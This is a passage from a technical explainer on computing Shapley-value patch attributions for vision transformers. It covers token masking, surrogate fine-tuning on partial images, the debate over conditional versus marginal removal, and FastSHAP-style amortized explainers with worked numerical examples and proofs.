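Merging patches limits how small a hidden region can be. *SpurLens* (2025), a study of misleading visual cues in models that process both images and text, dropped tokens from Qwen2-VL. This model divides images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels but later merges them in groups of four, so the smallest region the study could remove cleanly was 28 by 28 pixels. In models with several components, the mask must also extend beyond the image transformer. Piseno and colleagues apply it again where their robot model combines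 the image with language, because the model could otherwise use the hidden tokens there.

When the players are objects or irregular segments rather than patches, a region to be hidden may cover only part of a patch, so the method needs a rule for whether to hide that patch. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch lies in the region, which removes slightly too much. Piseno and colleagues hide a patch only if more than half of it lies in the region, which can leave fragments of the region visible.

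### Token removal in recent work

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use token dropping to test whether a classifier relies on the object in a photograph or on its surroundings. They compute leave-one-out scores for the correct class by dropping one token at a time from ViT-Base, then divide the largest score outside the object's bounding box by the largest inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. In some photographs, that patch covered a watermark.

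They compared three versions of ViT-Base on 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for the version trained on labelled images. The other two were first trained on unlabelled images, and their averages were 0.35 with the DINO method and 0.68 with MAE. Models with the same architecture can thus differ considerably in how much they rely on the background.

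Ratios based on Shapley values could differ, because a patch's leave-one-out score carries only 1/196 of the weight in its Shapley value.

Overwriting patches also remains common, even for transformers. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), for example, tests explanations of vision transformers by setting an image's 196 patches to zero one after another.

Kang and colleagues argue that dropping a token keeps the input within the range that the model can naturally handle. They illustrate this with eight partly masked photographs that the transformers still classified correctly and ResNet-50 did not. For example, ResNet-50 classified a panda as a soccer ball. Eight selected examples are weak evidence, and the argument is most plausible when only one token is missing. Shapley values also depend on images with far more patches hidden, since the formula gives half of its weight to sets with at most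 97 visible patches.

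## Teaching the classifier to predict from partial images

Attention masking removes a patch cleanly, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier makes a sensible prediction from the remaining patches. An ordinary classifier trains only on complete images. Of the 2¹⁹⁶ predictions that make up the game for one image, only v(all) uses the complete image, and ordinary training doesn't directly constrain the rest.

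One faulty prediction can distort the scores. In the earlier three-patch game, patch A alone gives a probability of 0.60. If the classifier outputs 0.30 instead and its other seven predictions stay the same, A's Shapley value falls from 0.45 to 0.35 and B's rises from 0.35 to 0.40. C, which previously had no effect on any prediction, scores 0.05. B now ranks above A, although the prediction for the complete image hasn't changed.

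*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same point about models in general. A model can match the true function exactly on realistic inputs, and so make no errors in testing, but still have very different Shapley values from that function because the two differ on unrealistic inputs.

### Two ways to train on partial images

The more direct remedy is to train the classifier with random masking from the start. Each training step hides a random set of patches and applies the usual classification loss. People then explain the same network they use for prediction. However, this doesn't help anyone who wants to explain an existing classifier trained only on complete images.

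For that case, Covert and colleagues make a copy of the classifier and fine-tune it on partial images. They call this copy the surrogate. Its loss for one image and one set of visible patches is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of difference that appears in the formula for missingness bias:

loss = Σ f_c(x) × log[ f_c(x) / g_c(x_s) ]

The sum covers all classes c. f_c(x) is the probability that the original classifier gives to class c for the complete image x, and g_c(x_s) is the probability that the surrogate gives to class c when it receives only the patches in s. If the original gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.10, and the surrogate gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the loss is 0.23. Training changes only the surrogate's weights. It needs no labels, because the target is the original classifier's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

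To choose the visible patches, Covert and colleagues draw a number uniformly from 0 to 196 and then pick that many patches at random. If they instead tossed a coin for each patch, the number of visible patches would nearly always lie between 77 and 119, and the surrogate would hardly ever train on almost empty or almost complete images. The Shapley formula gives those images as much weight as half-empty ones.

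In *FastSHAP*, the method on which ViT Shapley builds, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) instead use the KernelSHAP weights, which favour very small and very large sets. They note that this choice does not change the ideal surrogate. It can still affect a real one, because a network with limited training tends to be most accurate on the kinds of sets it trained on most.

### What the ideal surrogate predicts

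The surrogate is trained to reproduce the original classifier's full-image prediction from only part of the image, which is usually impossible. The same visible dog's ear could appear in many different photographs, and the classifier may be more confident about some of them than others. A short proof shows that the surrogate minimizes the loss by predicting the average of the classifier's outputs for those photographs.

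Fix the visible patches, and let m_c be the average of f_c(x) over all complete images that contain them. The surrogate must make the same prediction g_c for all of these images, so its average loss is

average of [ Σ f_c(x) log f_c(x) ] − Σ m_c log g_c.

The first term does not depend on the surrogate. The second can be rewritten as

− Σ m_c log g_c = Σ m_c log( m_c / g_c ) − Σ m_c log m_c.

The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between m and g, which is never negative and equals zero only when g_c = m_c for every class. The average loss is therefore lowest when the surrogate outputs m, the expected full-image prediction given the visible patches. This holds for every set of patches, because each has some chance of being drawn.

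Suppose the original classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.90 in half of the photographs containing a particular ear and 0.50 in the other half. When only that ear is visible, the ideal surrogate outputs the average, 0.70.

The ideal surrogate reproduces the original classifier's prediction when every patch is visible, and outputs the classifier's average prediction over the dataset when none are. The patch scores therefore add up to the difference between the prediction for the image and that average.

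A similar proof shows that a classifier trained with masking from the start would ideally output the true probability of each class given the visible patches. The two ideals are the same if the original classifier outputs the true class probabilities for complete images.

The proof assumes a fully flexible network and knowledge of all possible images, but real training sets are finite. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) shows that this kind of training converges to the average over the training data. With photographs, a given set of more than a few patches will usually occur in only one training image. A surrogate that memorised its training set could therefore match that average by giving the full-image prediction almost regardless of what was hidden. A useful surrogate has to generalise from similar images, which can be tested only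 on images outside the training set.

### The patch-removal experiment

Covert and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning on three datasets: ImageNette, Oxford-IIIT Pets (photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog) and MURA (X-rays of bones and joints, labelled normal or abnormal). They hid increasing numbers of random patches and measured the KL divergence between ViT-Base's predictions for complete and partial images.

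Five methods left the classifier unchanged: attention masking before the softmax, attention masking after it, zeroed pixels, zeroed embeddings and random replacement patches. Two others fine-tuned it, one with attention masking and the other with zeroed pixels.

Most methods did well when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, particularly on ImageNette, where the objects are large. As more patches were removed, the unchanged classifier's predictions moved further from its predictions for the complete images. The two fine-tuned versions performed best at every level of removal. They were about equally good, so how missing patches are marked seems to matter little once a classifier has trained on partial images.

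Even an ideal surrogate would have a divergence above zero, because hiding patches removes information. According to the proof above, this unavoidable part is the same for all methods, so differences in divergence reflect how well each method handles missing patches.

The comparison uses KL divergence, which favours the fine-tuned versions because they were trained to reduce it. Accuracy against the true labels is a more independent test, and it gave similar results.

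The unchanged classifier works well on too narrow a range of partial images for computing Shapley values, which place about three quarters of their total weight on images with more than a quarter of the patches hidden. A leave-one-out score hides only one patch, so it needs fine-tuning much less.

### Why Jain and colleagues found retraining unnecessary

Jain and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a second ViT-S on ImageNet with half of each image's patches dropped, then removed patches from test images and counted how often each model's predicted class changed. The rates were similar for the standard model and the one trained on partial images.

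Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. In the earlier example, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, but "dog" remains the predicted class. Jain and colleagues' measure would show no change, whereas v(s) in a Shapley calculation falls by 0.30. A classifier's labels can therefore stay stable even when its probabilities are too unreliable for patch scores.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Covert and colleagues also found a gap in accuracy, which depends only on the predicted class. Jain and colleagues also tested heavy removal, with curves that extend to images missing at least 150 of the 196 patches. But their retrained model had trained only with half the patches missing, so its training included no nearly empty images. The two groups also used different model sizes and datasets, and Jain and colleagues measured whether a prediction stayed the same rather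 than whether it was correct.

Both results can therefore be true. The unchanged transformer is adequate for testing whether the predicted label stays the same when patches are removed, at least for ViT-S on ImageNet. But Shapley values need accurate probabilities for sets of patches of every size, and the experiment by Covert and colleagues is more relevant to that requirement.

### Correcting the output instead of the network

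MCal, the output correction by Sridhar and colleagues, would avoid fine-tuning altogether. It replaces the logits z, the raw class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities, with

Wz + b

where W is a square table of learned numbers with one row and one column per class, and b is a list with one number per class. Ten classes require 110 numbers and 1,000 classes require 1,001,000.

Fitting W and b requires pairs of classifier outputs, one from a complete image and one from a partial version of it. The pairs need no human labels because the target is the class the classifier chose for the complete image. The loss has no local minima worse than the global one, so standard training methods converge to the best W and b for the data. In a test with different amounts of data, every fit finished within five seconds. With many classes and few pairs, however, the formula can overfit.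 Sridhar and colleagues suggest adding a penalty or keeping only the diagonal of W, which reduces the numbers to fit from 1,001,000 to 2,000.

MCal was tested with a vision transformer on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. On one of these datasets, the unchanged model had a missingness bias of 0.170. Attention masking without fine-tuning reduced it only to 0.150, which supports the view that masking alone may not be enough. MCal reduced it to 0.009. On the brain scans, retraining the whole network gave the lowest bias of any method, at 0.0007.

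The comparison with retraining wasn't entirely even, because MCal used a separate formula for each of 16 removal levels, while one retrained network handled them all. That network was trained with each patch hidden half the time. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal usually did worse than retraining when it used a single formula for all levels.

They also found that LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans improved after the correction. They tested this by keeping only the top-ranked patches and measuring how much the model's confidence dropped. But MCal also made the model less sensitive to missing patches in general, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean the ranking was better.

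MCal has a more basic problem for computing Shapley values, because its training target is a class rather than a probability. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.60 for every complete image that contains certain patches. The surrogate's target for those patches is 0.60, but MCal's is 1, since "dog" is always the chosen class. The Shapley values would then divide up a different quantity from the probability the classifier reported. Using the original probabilities as targets would fix this, but Sridhar and colleagues did not test that version.

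With separate formulas for different removal levels, a patch can also receive credit even if it leaves the raw class scores unchanged, because revealing it can switch the calculation from one formula to the next.

MCal is therefore a reasonable fallback when a user can get a model's class scores but can't change its weights, as with some commercial models. When the user can fine-tune the vision transformer, the surrogate remains the safer choice, because MCal has not yet been shown to give accurate probabilities for individual sets of patches.

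### Whose behaviour do the scores describe?

One problem with fine-tuning is that the Shapley values then describe the surrogate rather than the original classifier. Jain and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from a retrained model might not hold for the original. The surrogate may be a poor copy, and even with a perfect one, the Shapley values can give credit to patches that the original classifier ignores.

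Suppose a classifier detects tench, a freshwater fish often photographed in an angler's hands. Each image has two patches, one where the fish can appear and one where the angler's face can appear. Half of the images show both the fish and the face, and the other half show neither. The classifier uses only the fish patch and outputs 1 if that patch shows a fish and 0 otherwise.

When the fish patch is hidden and the face is visible, the ideal surrogate outputs 1, because every image with a face also has a fish. This output follows conditional removal, which averages the original classifier's predictions over images that match the visible patches. Marginal removal instead fills the hidden patches with content from randomly chosen images, whether or not it fits the visible ones. Half of those images contain a fish, so the average prediction is 0.50.

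| Visible patches | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| fish | 1 | 1 |
| face | 1 | 0.50 |
| fish and face | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the fish** | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Shapley value of the face** | 0.25 | 0 |

Conditional removal gives the face half of the credit, even though changing the face never changes the classifier's output. This does not break the null-player rule, because the rule applies to the game defined by the surrogate's predictions, and the face affects those predictions.

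### The case for conditional removal

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal removal tests a model on inputs that could never occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where marginal removal can combine "never married" with "husband". For photographs, marginal removal produces a mosaic of patches from unrelated scenes. A classifier may behave erratically on such a mosaic, which is the same problem fine-tuning was meant to solve.

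Marginal removal can also conceal what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned a second version with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. Marginal removal gave sex a score of zero in the second version. Conditional removal produced similar explanations for both versions, because the second could still get the same information from other features.

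A further test used artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. Each data point had 20 features, and in outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. Marginal removal failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors.

### The case against it

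In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an abstract version of the fish-and-face example to argue against conditional removal. They argue that an explanation should identify the inputs that cause the model's output, which requires changing one input without changing the others. Marginal removal does this, but conditional removal changes what one would expect the other inputs to be. A feature may therefore get a non-zero score because of its correlations in the data, even if the model does not use it.

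Frye and colleagues explained a model that used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of these answers and measured how much each answer improved accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original model. Frye and colleagues regard this agreement as an advantage because the scores show which features carry information about the outcome. But it also means that, for a very accurate model, the scores describe the data more than the model itself.

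*Threading the Needle* shows that scores based on conditional removal can also be manipulated through a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, even when the scores are calculated accurately. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third approach, which credits a feature for both its direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effects through other features. This requires knowing how the features cause one another, which would be hard to specify for patches of a photograph.

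The disagreement is mostly about what the scores should mean. Conditional removal measures how much a patch reveals about the classifier's prediction, while marginal removal measures how the output responds when the patch's content changes. Conditional removal is the better default for images, because marginal removal creates mosaics of unrelated patches, which are a poor test of a classifier trained on photographs. However, a high score under conditional removal doesn't prove that the original classifier uses the patch.

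### What to check before trusting the surrogate

In some of the maps that Covert and colleagues produced, high scores fall on an angler's face as well as his tench, on a chainsaw user's clothing or on the sky around a parachute. They conclude that the model is prone to rely on background features that correlate with the class. They may be right, but fine-tuning the surrogate could also have produced these scores. When the fish is hidden, the surrogate can reduce its loss by learning to predict "tench" from the face, even if the original classifier never did so.

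Testing the original classifier can help separate the two explanations. A user can replace the face in the complete photograph with plausible background and see whether the probability of "tench" changes. A change means the original classifier responds to that part of the image. If nothing changes, the face may still matter as a backup, like the dog's second ear, so the user should repeat the test with parts of the fish covered as well. Little or no change across many such edits would suggest that the face got its credit only through correlation.

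The surrogate also needs testing on images held out from its training. For complete images, its probabilities should be close to the original classifier's, because the patch scores add up to the difference between the surrogate's predictions for the complete image and for the fully hidden one. When every patch is hidden, its output should match the original's average prediction. Its KL divergence should be compared with the unchanged classifier's at several levels of patch removal, because a good average can conceal poor predictions for nearly empty images.

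The surrogate's training images can also change the scores, even for the same classifier and photograph. A surrogate trained on photographs in which anglers rarely appear with other classes will treat a face as stronger evidence for "tench" than one trained on a more varied collection. Anyone who publishes a patch map should therefore state which images were used to train the surrogate.

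## Training a network to predict the Shapley values

The surrogate gives usable probabilities for partial images, but KernelSHAP still has to start again for every new image. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, trains a second network, the explainer, to avoid this. The explainer takes a complete image and outputs an estimated Shapley value for every patch in one forward pass. It is trained once, and each later explanation takes little computation, an approach known as amortization. Covert and colleagues, who presented ViT Shapley at the same conference a year later, use this training method with a vision transformer as the explainer.

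### Training without the correct answers

Training an explainer on images paired with their true Shapley values would require computing those values for every training image. KernelSHAP takes 30 minutes to 2 hours per image, so it would need between 197 and 789 days for the 9,469 training images in ImageNette.

FastSHAP avoids this by training on the regression loss that KernelSHAP minimises. KernelSHAP looks for the 196 scores that give the lowest loss for a single image. FastSHAP looks for the network weights that give the lowest average loss over all the training images. For one image, one class and one set s of visible patches, the loss is

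[ v(s) − v(none) − Σ aᵢ ]²

where aᵢ is the explainer's score for patch i and the sum covers the patches in s. The surrogate provides v(s) and v(none). The explainer always receives the complete image, and s only determines which of its scores the loss adds up.

The theorem behind KernelSHAP guarantees that, for a single image, the Shapley values have the lowest average loss of any scores that satisfy efficiency. Jethani and colleagues extend this result to a network. The training loss is an average of separate losses, one for each image and class. A sufficiently flexible network can minimise all of them at once, in which case it outputs the exact Shapley values.

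As with the ideal surrogate, the proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so a real explainer's scores are only estimates.

### Drawing the sets of patches

Each training step draws sets of patches according to the KernelSHAP weights. It picks a size k between 1 and d − 1, with probability proportional to 1/[k(d − k)], then picks k patches at random. With 196 patches, only about 0.2 per cent of draws have size 98, and about half leave at most ten patches visible or at most ten hidden.

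This is consistent with the Shapley formula, which gives every set size the same weight. The loss compares totals, and errors in 98 scores usually add up to a larger discrepancy than an error in one. On average, the squared discrepancy from score errors is 49 times as large for a set of 98 patches as for a single patch. Single-patch sets come up 49 times as often, so the two sizes influence training equally. The same holds for every other size.

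### Making the scores add up

The scores must sum to v(all) − v(none), but the raw outputs of a network generally don't. FastSHAP therefore divides the shortfall or excess equally among the patches. If rᵢ is the raw output for patch i, the corrected score is

aᵢ = rᵢ + [ v(all) − v(none) − Σ rⱼ ] / d

where the sum covers all d patches. This correction, called additive efficient normalization, never increases the total squared error. The errors in the raw scores consist of an average error, which is the same for every patch, and each patch's deviation from that average. Since the correct total is known, the correction removes the average error completely and leaves the deviations unchanged. An individual score may still get worse.

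Jethani and colleagues tested the correction on two tabular datasets, one on personal income from a census (12 features) and one on company bankruptcies (96 features). The table shows the average distance (the square root of the summed squared errors) between the explainer's scores and accurate KernelSHAP values.

| When the correction applies | Census | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| During training and use | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
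| During use only | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |

They also tried adding a penalty to the loss for scores with the wrong total. This increased the distance in all three cases.

Most of the benefit comes from applying the correction during training, probably because errors in the total otherwise dominate the loss. With 196 patches, adding the same error to every score raises the loss about 950 times as much as errors that have the same sum of squares but cancel out in the total. Without the correction, much of the training would go into learning a total that the surrogate already provides.

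For images, Jethani and colleagues left out the correction and found that the explanations were still good. This is partly because, without the efficiency constraint, the scores that minimize the loss differ from the Shapley values by the same amount for every patch. In the three-patch game they are 0.47, 0.37 and 0.02 instead of 0.45, 0.35 and 0. The ranking is the same, so a test that removes patches in order of importance gives the same result for both sets of scores. The correction matters more to someone who wants to know how much of the prediction each patch accounts for.

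### One training step

For each image, a training step works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on the complete image to get raw scores.
2. Run the surrogate on the complete image to get v(all), and correct the scores so that they satisfy efficiency.
3. Draw several sets of patches, and run the surrogate on each.
4. For each set, subtract the sum of its patches' scores from the rise in probability, and square the difference.
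5. Average the squared differences, and adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the average. The surrogate's weights stay fixed.

In the three-patch game, suppose the explainer's raw scores for A, B and C are 0.30, 0.30 and 0. They sum to 0.60, but the correct total is 0.80, so each patch receives a third of the missing 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.367, 0.367 and 0.067. This adjustment makes C's previously correct score wrong, but it reduces the total squared error from 0.025 to 0.012.

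Suppose the step draws the set containing only A. Revealing A raises the probability by 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60, while A's score is 0.367. The squared difference is 0.133², or 0.018.

To reduce the squared difference, the explainer has to raise A's score. Because the total is fixed, the scores of B and C must each fall by half as much. If A rises by 0.02 and the others fall by 0.01, the scores become 0.387, 0.357 and 0.057, and the squared difference drops to 0.013. All three scores are now closer to the Shapley values of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.

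Repeating the step with this set alone would eventually push A's score to 0.50, which is too high. The complementary set, B and C, accounts for 0.40 of the 0.80 total, which leaves 0.40 for A. Training on both sets pulls A's score towards 0.45. With more patches, one pair of sets rarely gives the exact answer, but the errors average out over many draws.

This example leaves out that training changes the scores indirectly, through the network's weights. Changing the weights also affects the scores for other images, so a change that improves the score of one dog's ear can improve the scores of ears in other photographs.

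### How ViT Shapley trains its explainer

FastSHAP's image explainer was a modified ResNet-50 that produced a 14 by 14 grid of scores. Covert and colleagues use the same ViT-Base design for the explainer as for the classifier, but replace the final classification layer with a new output head. The head converts each patch's final token into one score per class, using one extra self-attention block followed by three fully connected layers whose width is four times the length of a token. They keep the class token because this worked better with a pretrained network, but they don't use its output.

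The explainer scores all classes at once, so for the ten classes in ImageNette it outputs 1,960 numbers per image. Scoring every class requires no extra surrogate runs, because each run already gives a probability for every class. The efficiency correction applies to each class separately.

Covert and colleagues start the explainer from the surrogate's weights and then train all the layers, including the copied ones. They considered starting from the original classifier or from a transformer trained on another task, but the surrogate gave the best results. The surrogate has already learned to recognise useful features in partial images, although the explainer always receives complete ones.

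They also found that training was more stable when they passed the explainer's outputs through the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. This limit doesn't exclude any correct score, because a Shapley value here is an average of differences between probabilities and always lies within that range. The function has to come before the efficiency correction, since applying it afterwards could change the total again.

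Each update uses 64 images and 32 sets of patches per image, drawn in complementary pairs. Training runs for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) with random crops, flips and colour changes. Covert and colleagues keep the version with the lowest loss on separate validation images.

For a single image, 32 sets would be far too few to determine 196 scores by regression. Even over all 100 epochs, the surrogate evaluates only about 3,200 sets per ImageNette photograph, whereas KernelSHAP needed at least 300,000 runs for its estimates to converge. The explainer needs fewer sets per image because it learns from all the images together. Training still takes about 30 million surrogate runs in total.

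Large batches also make training more stable, because the gradient from one image and one set is very noisy. Using more images per update reduces all of this noise, but using more sets per image reduces only the part that comes from choosing sets at random. Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets and found that using more sets per input generally made the explainer more accurate. Pairing each set with its complement helped at every number of sets they tried.

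Covert and colleagues trained their explainers on two GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, putting the surrogate on one and the explainer on the other because memory was limited. Training took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA, not counting the time to fine-tune the surrogate. At the speeds given earlier, KernelSHAP could explain between 10 and 38 ImageNette images in 19 hours. Training an explainer is therefore not worthwhile for a handful of images, but it soon saves time on a whole dataset if its lower accuracy is acceptable.

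A trained explainer needs one forward pass per image. The efficiency correction adds one run of the surrogate to compute v(all). It also uses v(none), which is the same for every image and can be stored.

Efficiency is the only Shapley property that the correction guarantees. A patch that never affects the surrogate's prediction should score zero, but the explainer may give it a small positive or negative score. For a classifier whose probabilities sum to 1, each patch's scores should sum to zero across classes, but the correction does not enforce this either. A user can add up a patch's scores as a quick check, although a sum of zero doesn't prove that the individual scores are right.

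### How the loss relates to the error

Because the explainer never trains on true Shapley values, a lower loss might seem to reveal little about the accuracy of its scores. Covert and colleagues prove that the two are closely linked. Their Theorem 1 applies to any explainer that satisfies efficiency:

average distance ≤ √[ 2H × (L − L*) ]

The distance is again the square root of the summed squared errors in an image's patch scores. L is the explainer's expected loss, and L* is the loss the exact Shapley values would have. H is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1). For d = 196 patches, H is about 5.85, so 2H is about 11.7. If L falls to L*, the average distance must fall to zero.

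Their proof relies on strong convexity, which means the loss rises at least quadratically as the scores move away from the best ones. For a single image and class, a direct calculation gives the stronger result that the squared distance from the best scores equals 2H times the excess loss L − L*.

Let eᵢ = aᵢ − φᵢ be the error in patch i's score. The explainer's scores and the Shapley values have the same total, so the errors sum to zero. For a set s, let e(s) be the sum of its patches' errors, and let r(s) be the part of the rise in probability that the Shapley values fail to reproduce. The loss for that set is

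[ r(s) − e(s) ]² = r(s)² − 2 r(s) e(s) + e(s)².

Averaging over the random sets turns the first term into L*. The middle term averages to zero because the Shapley values have the lowest loss among values with the same total. If the average weren't zero, moving the Shapley values slightly in the direction of the errors, or in the opposite direction, would lower the loss without changing the total. The excess loss is therefore the average of e(s)².

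Squaring e(s) gives a term eᵢ² for each patch in s and a term eᵢeⱼ for each ordered pair of different patches in s. Let b be the probability that a given patch is in s, and c the probability that two given patches both are. Then

L − L* = b × Σ eᵢ² + c × Σ eᵢeⱼ

where the second sum covers all ordered pairs of different patches. Since the errors sum to zero, so does the square of their sum, and the second sum must equal −Σ eᵢ². This leaves

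L − L* = (b − c) × Σ eᵢ².

The difference b − c is the probability that s contains one given patch but not another. In a random set of size k, that probability is

k(d − k) / [ d(d − 1) ]

and the probability of drawing size k is

d / [ 2H × k(d − k) ].

The factor 2H makes the probabilities of all the sizes sum to 1. Multiplying the two expressions cancels k(d − k) and gives 1/[2H(d − 1)] for every size, which is why all sizes have equal influence. Adding up the d − 1 sizes gives b − c = 1/(2H), so

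Σ eᵢ² = 2H × (L − L*).

The three-patch game confirms this for the corrected scores of 0.367, 0.367 and 0.067.

| Visible patches | Rise above v(none) | Sum of scores | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.367 | 0.0178 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.367 | 0.0011 |
| C | 0 | 0.067 | 0.0044 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.733 | 0.0044 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.433 | 0.0044 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.433 | 0.0011 |

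All six sets are equally likely, so the expected loss is the mean of the last column, 0.00556. The exact Shapley values have a loss of 0.00167, so the excess is 0.00389. With three patches, H = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so the squared distance should be 3 × 0.00389 = 0.0117 and the distance 0.108. The errors in the three scores are −0.083, 0.017 and 0.067, and their squares sum to 0.0117, as predicted.

Over many images, the equality still holds for the mean squared distance. Theorem 1 has an inequality only because it concerns the average distance, which can't exceed the square root of the mean squared distance. If the scores for one image are exact and those for another are off by a distance of 0.20, the average distance is 0.10, but the formula gives 0.14.

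Covert and colleagues advise against using their bound to measure an explainer's accuracy because it is loose and L* is unknown. The equality shows that looseness is a minor problem, since it comes only from averaging over images and estimating the loss on a finite sample. Not knowing L* is more serious. Setting it to zero gives a valid bound, but even a perfect explainer for the three-patch game would appear to have an error of up to 0.071.

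The theorem also covers only the difference between the explainer's scores and the Shapley values of the surrogate's game. It doesn't show whether the surrogate represents the original classifier well.

### Comparing explainers by their loss

L* is no obstacle when comparing two explainers, because it depends on the game and not on the explainer. If both explain the same surrogate on the same images and classes, and both satisfy efficiency, then L* cancels:

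difference in mean squared distance = 2H × difference in expected loss

For example, an explainer that gives every patch in the three-patch game the same score of 0.267 has an expected loss of 0.0389. This is 0.0333 more than the loss in the previous example, so the squared distance from its scores to the Shapley values is larger by 3 × 0.0333 = 0.10. Computing the two squared distances directly gives 0.1117 and 0.0117, which also differ by 0.10.

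Developers can therefore choose the better explainer without computing any Shapley values. Covert and colleagues do so using a fixed collection of images and patch sets held out from training. The measured difference between explainers is still an estimate, because the collection contains only a small fraction of the possible sets.

They used this method to compare six explainer designs on ImageNette. In the table, the backbone is the part of the network copied from a pretrained model, and a frozen backbone keeps its original weights. U-Net is a convolutional network originally developed to mark regions in biomedical images.

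| Explainer | Extra attention block | Backbone | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | No | Frozen | 4.332 | 4.351 |
| Pretrained transformer | No | Trained | 4.331 | 4.351 |
| Pretrained transformer | Yes | Frozen | 4.319 | 4.339 |
| Pretrained transformer | Yes | Trained | 4.309 | 4.318 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | Not stated | Trained | 4.331 | 4.341 |
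| U-Net | Not applicable | Trained | 4.332 | 4.338 |

The best design adds the extra attention block and also trains the backbone. On the test images, adding the block to a frozen backbone lowers the loss by 0.012, and training the backbone as well lowers it by another 0.021. Without the block, training the backbone does not change the test loss.

Covert and colleagues cite these results as evidence that an explainer should start from a pretrained model. The table supports this for the best design but not in general, because the pretrained transformers without the extra block did slightly worse on the test images than the one trained from scratch. The table gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

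The paper does not explain the scale of these losses. Squared differences between probabilities would normally average well below 1, so the figures must include some scaling factor, and multiplying the gaps by 11.7 would not give actual errors. All six test losses lie within 1 per cent of each other, but each includes the same unknown L*. If L* makes up most of the loss, a small difference in the total could correspond to a large difference in the accuracy of the scores.

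## How accurate the explainer is, and other ways to build one

Comparing the losses of two explainers shows which is more accurate, but not whether either is accurate enough. Checking that requires nearly exact Shapley values for at least a few images, which KernelSHAP can provide if it runs until its estimates converge.

### Checking against converged values

Both methods must use the same surrogate, because the explainer learns the Shapley values of the surrogate's game. For each image and class, each method produces a list of 196 scores. The distance between the two lists measures errors in the scores' values. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the lists is to linear, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree.

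Correlation alone can miss errors in the scores. In the three-patch game, the scores 0.358, 0.308 and 0.133 have the right total and a Pearson correlation of 1 with the exact values of 0.45, 0.35 and 0. But they are too close to their average, so patch C gets 0.133 even though it never changes the probability. The Euclidean distance between the scores and the exact values does show this error, at 0.167.

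Covert and colleagues compared the explainer's scores with the converged values on 100 random ImageNette images. The correlation was nearly 0.8 for the target class and averaged nearly 0.7 for the other classes. KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 runs per image to match the explainer's accuracy, or 40,000 with paired sampling. The converged values still contain some noise, which lowers the correlation, so the explainer's true accuracy may be slightly higher.

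The correlation of 0.8 for the target class leaves room for large errors in a single image. Even after the best linear adjustment, the typical error in a patch's score is 60 per cent of the standard deviation of the scores across the image. At 0.7, the correlation for other classes, it is 71 per cent. If the scores followed a bell curve, the explainer would misorder about one pair of patches in five for the target class and one in four for other classes. Some of these mistakes would involve patches with almost equal scores, where the order hardly matters.

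The insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove patches in order of their scores and track the class probability, also show a gap.

| Test | Explainer | Converged KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, target class (lower is better) | 0.691 | 0.589 |
| Insertion, target class (higher is better) | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Deletion, non-target classes (lower is better) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Insertion, non-target classes (higher is better) | 0.093 | 0.158 |

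A random order scores 0.951 on target-class deletion, so the explainer achieves about 72 per cent of the improvement over a random order that converged values achieve. On non-target insertion, where a random order scores 0.005, it achieves about 58 per cent. The explainer's figures match those that Covert and colleagues report for 1,000 images, whereas the KernelSHAP figures come from 100. The different samples probably don't explain the gap, since the margin of error on the KernelSHAP deletion score is 0.053.

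For a single image, the explainer's map is a reasonable guide to which regions matter most, but a poor guide to small differences between patches. It is even less reliable for questions such as which patches made the model consider a different class. Comparing maps by eye can miss the explainer's errors. Covert and colleagues describe its maps and the KernelSHAP maps as nearly identical in their examples, even though the two differ measurably.

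### When training pays for itself

In the 19 hours it took to train the ImageNette explainer, KernelSHAP could compute converged values for only 10 to 38 images. The time to train the surrogate doesn't affect this comparison, because both methods need one. The number of graphics cards might, since the explainer trained on two. If KernelSHAP ran on one, it could explain twice as many images in the same number of card-hours.

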